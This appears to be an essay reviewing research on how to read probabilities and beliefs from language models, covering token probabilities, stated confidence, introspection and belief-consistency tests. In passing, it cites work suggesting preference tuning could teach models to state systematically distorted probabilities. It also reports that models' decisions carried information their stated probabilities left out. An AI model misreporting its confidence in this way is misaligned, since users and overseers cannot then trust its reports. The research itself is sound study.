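Asking for the probability itself removes the second condition. The most accurate reply to "What is the probability of heads?" is "60 percent", so a model that always gives its best answer will report its estimate. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction.

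They also reinterpret the overconfidence many researchers have measured in the token probabilities of tuned models. If a model estimates that a certain date of birth is 55 percent likely and every other date is less likely, it should write that date every time. A token probability near 1 is then correct for a predictor, and comparing it with the 55 percent is a category error.

Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite work in which token probabilities did worse. They also concede that a model can't write out a very detailed distribution. They see these as faults in a model's knowledge or reasoning that better training can fix, whereas they attribute the problem with token probabilities to what the model is trained to do. In the abstract on the ICML website, where the title starts with *Position*, they call second-order prediction the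 only theoretically sound method. In the full paper, they make an exception for separately trained probability estimators.

I think the argument against token probabilities is sound for chat models that answer questions, but the argument for stated probabilities is weaker than it looks.

Treating the distribution as the model's belief assumes that training rewards the model for stating its probabilities honestly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that tuning a model on people's preferences could instead teach it to state systematically distorted probabilities.

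### When the text is a record

The objection doesn't apply when writers have seen the outcome and always report it. The frequencies in the text then equal the frequencies of the events, so a model that has learned the first has also learned the second. A weather station's log comes close to this. Ordinary prose doesn't, because people tend to mention what is unusual. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Prose also contains people's mistakes. If a tenth of the population says that the Earth is flat, a model that matches the population will output that claim a tenth of the time.

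The distribution is therefore much more likely to reflect what the model believes when a base model continues a column of past temperatures than when a chat model answers a question. The base model's training rewarded matching frequencies, and nothing in the prompt calls for a single best guess. The remaining question is whether the model has estimated well. The same holds for a model fine-tuned on real outcomes with a strictly proper score.

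Requeima and colleagues, who work with prompts of this kind, are careful about the word "belief". They describe their samples as coming from "what we may interpret as the LLM's predictive distribution", and they judge that distribution by its results. The model Mixtral 8x7B had a better average log score on 10 of 12 synthetic functions than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves with uncertainty. The user of a Gaussian process writes down its assumptions and can inspect them, but Requeima and colleagues say that with a language model, one has to show by experiment that the predictions are calibrated.

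The distributions also depend on what the numbers describe. In one experiment, Llama-3-70B received the same two data points with different descriptions. When the prompt described them as daily January temperatures in Montreal, about half of the probability moved below zero, and for May it moved above zero. For rainfall in San Diego, the predictions followed the correct seasonal trend, but the median stayed too close to the two given points.

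A forecaster may only need a distribution with a good track record, which is useful whether or not anyone calls it a belief. But a good record covers only questions like those already tested. If the distribution is what the model believes, it should also show up in the model's answers to differently worded questions and in its decisions.

### Asking a model about itself

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes the best-known case for reading probabilities directly. A researcher can test whether a model has learned English grammar by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are", or by quoting the same words and asking which word is most likely to come next. Asking tests the model's ability to report on the grammar as well as the grammar itself.

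Hu and Levy compared measuring probabilities directly with asking the model questions. They tested six models on tasks such as choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Direct measurement nearly always did best, and the less a question resembled plain continuation, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy suggest that sentence probabilities show a model's competence while its replies to questions show its performance, so a wrong reply doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

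Wagner and Abend reply that the two prompts set different tasks. If "are" is the most frequent continuation, its probability should match its frequency after the plain text, but should be close to 1 after the question. This rebuts Hu and Levy's claim that a perfect model would give identical distributions in both cases, but it doesn't explain why the models were less accurate when questioned. A model that always named the better sentence would score just as well on questions as on probabilities, so the models' answers were missing information that their probabilities contained.

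Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, support Hu and Levy's case with a different test. If a model could look up its own probabilities, its replies should predict them better than a nearly identical model's replies do. They found no evidence of this advantage across 21 open models, so anyone who wants to know a model's token probabilities has to read them directly instead of asking the model.

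Hu and Levy's models are old, though, and the result changes with newer ones. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 tuned models on emphasis. If the question is "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Every model gave the right version the higher probability more often than chance, and in small models comparing these probabilities was more accurate than questioning the model. But in the three largest Gemma 4 models, it was much more accurate to ask which sentence was better.

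Pasternak attributes this to models seldom emphasising words unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences low for reasons unrelated to their meaning. To test this, he replaced the capitals with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Both methods did worse, with a proportionally larger drop for sentence probabilities. Numbers have the same problem, because the probability of "47" depends both on how likely 47 is and on how readily the model writes "47" at all.

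### A spread of reports is not a spread of outcomes

Asking for a probability and then reading the token probabilities of the reply produces a distribution that is easy to misread. Suppose a model gives the same token probabilities in reply to two questions about tomorrow:

| Question | "60" | "70" | "80" | What the probabilities describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the high be, in °F? | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Which high the model would name |
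| What is the chance of rain, in percent? | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Which chance of rain the model would state |

The first row can serve as a forecast of the high if the conditions above hold. The second row shows how likely the model is to state each chance of rain. It isn't a forecast of the weather, because tomorrow it will either rain or not. The stated chance would vary from call to call, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the model were certain to write "70", the standard deviation would be zero, but the stated chance of a dry day would still be 30 percent. Li and colleagues train models towards that result.

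If a model is asked for the median of a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's high temperature, its token probabilities show how likely it is to write each value as the median. They don't show how uncertain it is about the temperature. The model might write "59" with probability 0.95 and still give a range of 45 to 70 if asked for one.

Averaging the reports makes sense, however. If one picks a report at random and it rains with the stated chance, the overall chance of rain is the average report, here 70 percent. Averaging also improves accuracy a little. If $r$ is the report, $\bar r$ its average, and $y$ is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, then

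$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-y)^2\big]=(\bar r-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

Whatever the weather, the average report therefore has a lower squared error than the expected squared error of a randomly drawn report, and the difference is the variance of the reports. In the example the gain is only 0.005. A larger benefit is that averages can separate two cases for which the model would write the same round number. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the average over the score tokens gave more accurate judgements than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

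The details of the average matter. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the reply with "0." and averages over the next digit $d$, using the midpoint of each interval:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

With probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 for the digits 6, 7 and 8, the formula gives 0.75. That is reasonable if the model would go on to write a second digit, as in 0.74. If it would stop after one digit, the average report is 0.70 and the formula is 0.05 too high.

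### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the internals of Gemma 3 27B to test whether its stated confidence is only a summary of its answer's token probabilities. If it were, asking for it would add nothing to a readout of those probabilities. The model answered trivia questions, and a second prompt showed it each question with its answer and asked for a confidence rating.

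The most informative place was the line break right after the answer. The network processes text in order, so at that point it can't yet take the request for a rating into account. The researchers copied the activations (the network's intermediate values) at the line break from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The stated confidence fell, although the text was unchanged, and copying in the reverse direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not consistently raise or lower it. The same kinds of intervention had no effect one token later, or just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities of the answer's first token.

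Six measures based on the answer's logprobs together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. The swaps are better evidence than these percentages, because the activations consist of thousands of numbers and so have an advantage over six measures in explaining variance. Together, the two results suggest that the network evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

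Even with this extra information, the stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones better than the token probabilities did. It scored 0.71, and the answer's average logprob scored 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues think the stored evaluation is the main route to a rating, though not necessarily the only one, and they leave open whether it amounts to introspection. They found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model and in a reasoning model. These results concern confidence in a single answer. If they carry over to forecasts, the network may hold information about a number's reliability that its token probabilities don't reflect.

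### Testing for belief

A belief should survive a change of wording. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently framed questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three fields. One field was kidney disease, where the model had to judge whether a patient should be tested. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then checked whether a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case could account for all 16 replies. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

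$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=a+b\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $b$ above zero, so that a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. In the most capable models, a value of $z$ inferred from some of the replies ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly on the others. In weaker models it did much worse.

Some of the questions were equivalent and should have led to the same decisions. A model could be told to act if the probability is above 33 percent, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains two points for a win and loses one for a loss. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to act when the question was about a bet, but the strongest models hardly showed this effect. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other replies combined.

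This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of strong models, but it doesn't show that a numeric readout measures the belief, because Smolin and Wilder used written replies. A simple check would be to add up the readout's probabilities for all highs above 20 °C and compare the total with the model's stated chance of a high above 20 °C and with its choices between bets on that event.

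Comparing a model's probabilities with its decisions allows a stricter test. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability includes all the information the model has about the diagnosis, the decision should not help predict the diagnosis any further. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30 percent for each patient in a group, and 40 percent of those it decides to treat turn out to be ill, compared with 20 percent of the others. Its decisions then reflect information that its stated probability left out. Decisions must also shift consistently as the stated probability rises, because a model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would meet the first requirement.

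In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models. The method requires no assumptions about a model's preferences and works for probabilities obtained in any way, including from a readout.

Beliefs should also change properly with evidence. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of the next change, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident now:

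$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}\mid p_t]=p_t$$

This limits how much beliefs should move. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50 percent, gets a hint that is right 80 percent of the time, and then learns the outcome. If the forecaster moves to 80 or 20 percent after the hint and to 100 or 0 percent after the outcome, the total squared movement averages 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.5 × 0.5. If the forecaster overreacts to the hint and moves to 90 or 10 percent, the total averages 0.16 + 0.17 = 0.33.

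*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) applied measures of this kind to leading models choosing chemical and biological experiments, and all of them overreacted to new data. Another language model estimated the models' beliefs by reading their reasoning, and these estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose. Akke and colleagues had to correct for measurement noise, because a belief measured too high by chance will probably be lower next time, which looks like overreaction. A readout taken without reasoning has no sampling noise, so it would suit this test well.

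The order of the evidence also affects the models' answers, though it shouldn't. In simulated trials described in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models to update by the rules of probability didn't remove the deviations.

When a model reasons before answering, a test could measure the belief it reaches in a single run or its average belief across runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate chains of thought about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variance in the replies came from differences between the chains. An average over many chains therefore describes the model across runs and, as in the cold-front example, may not match any single run.
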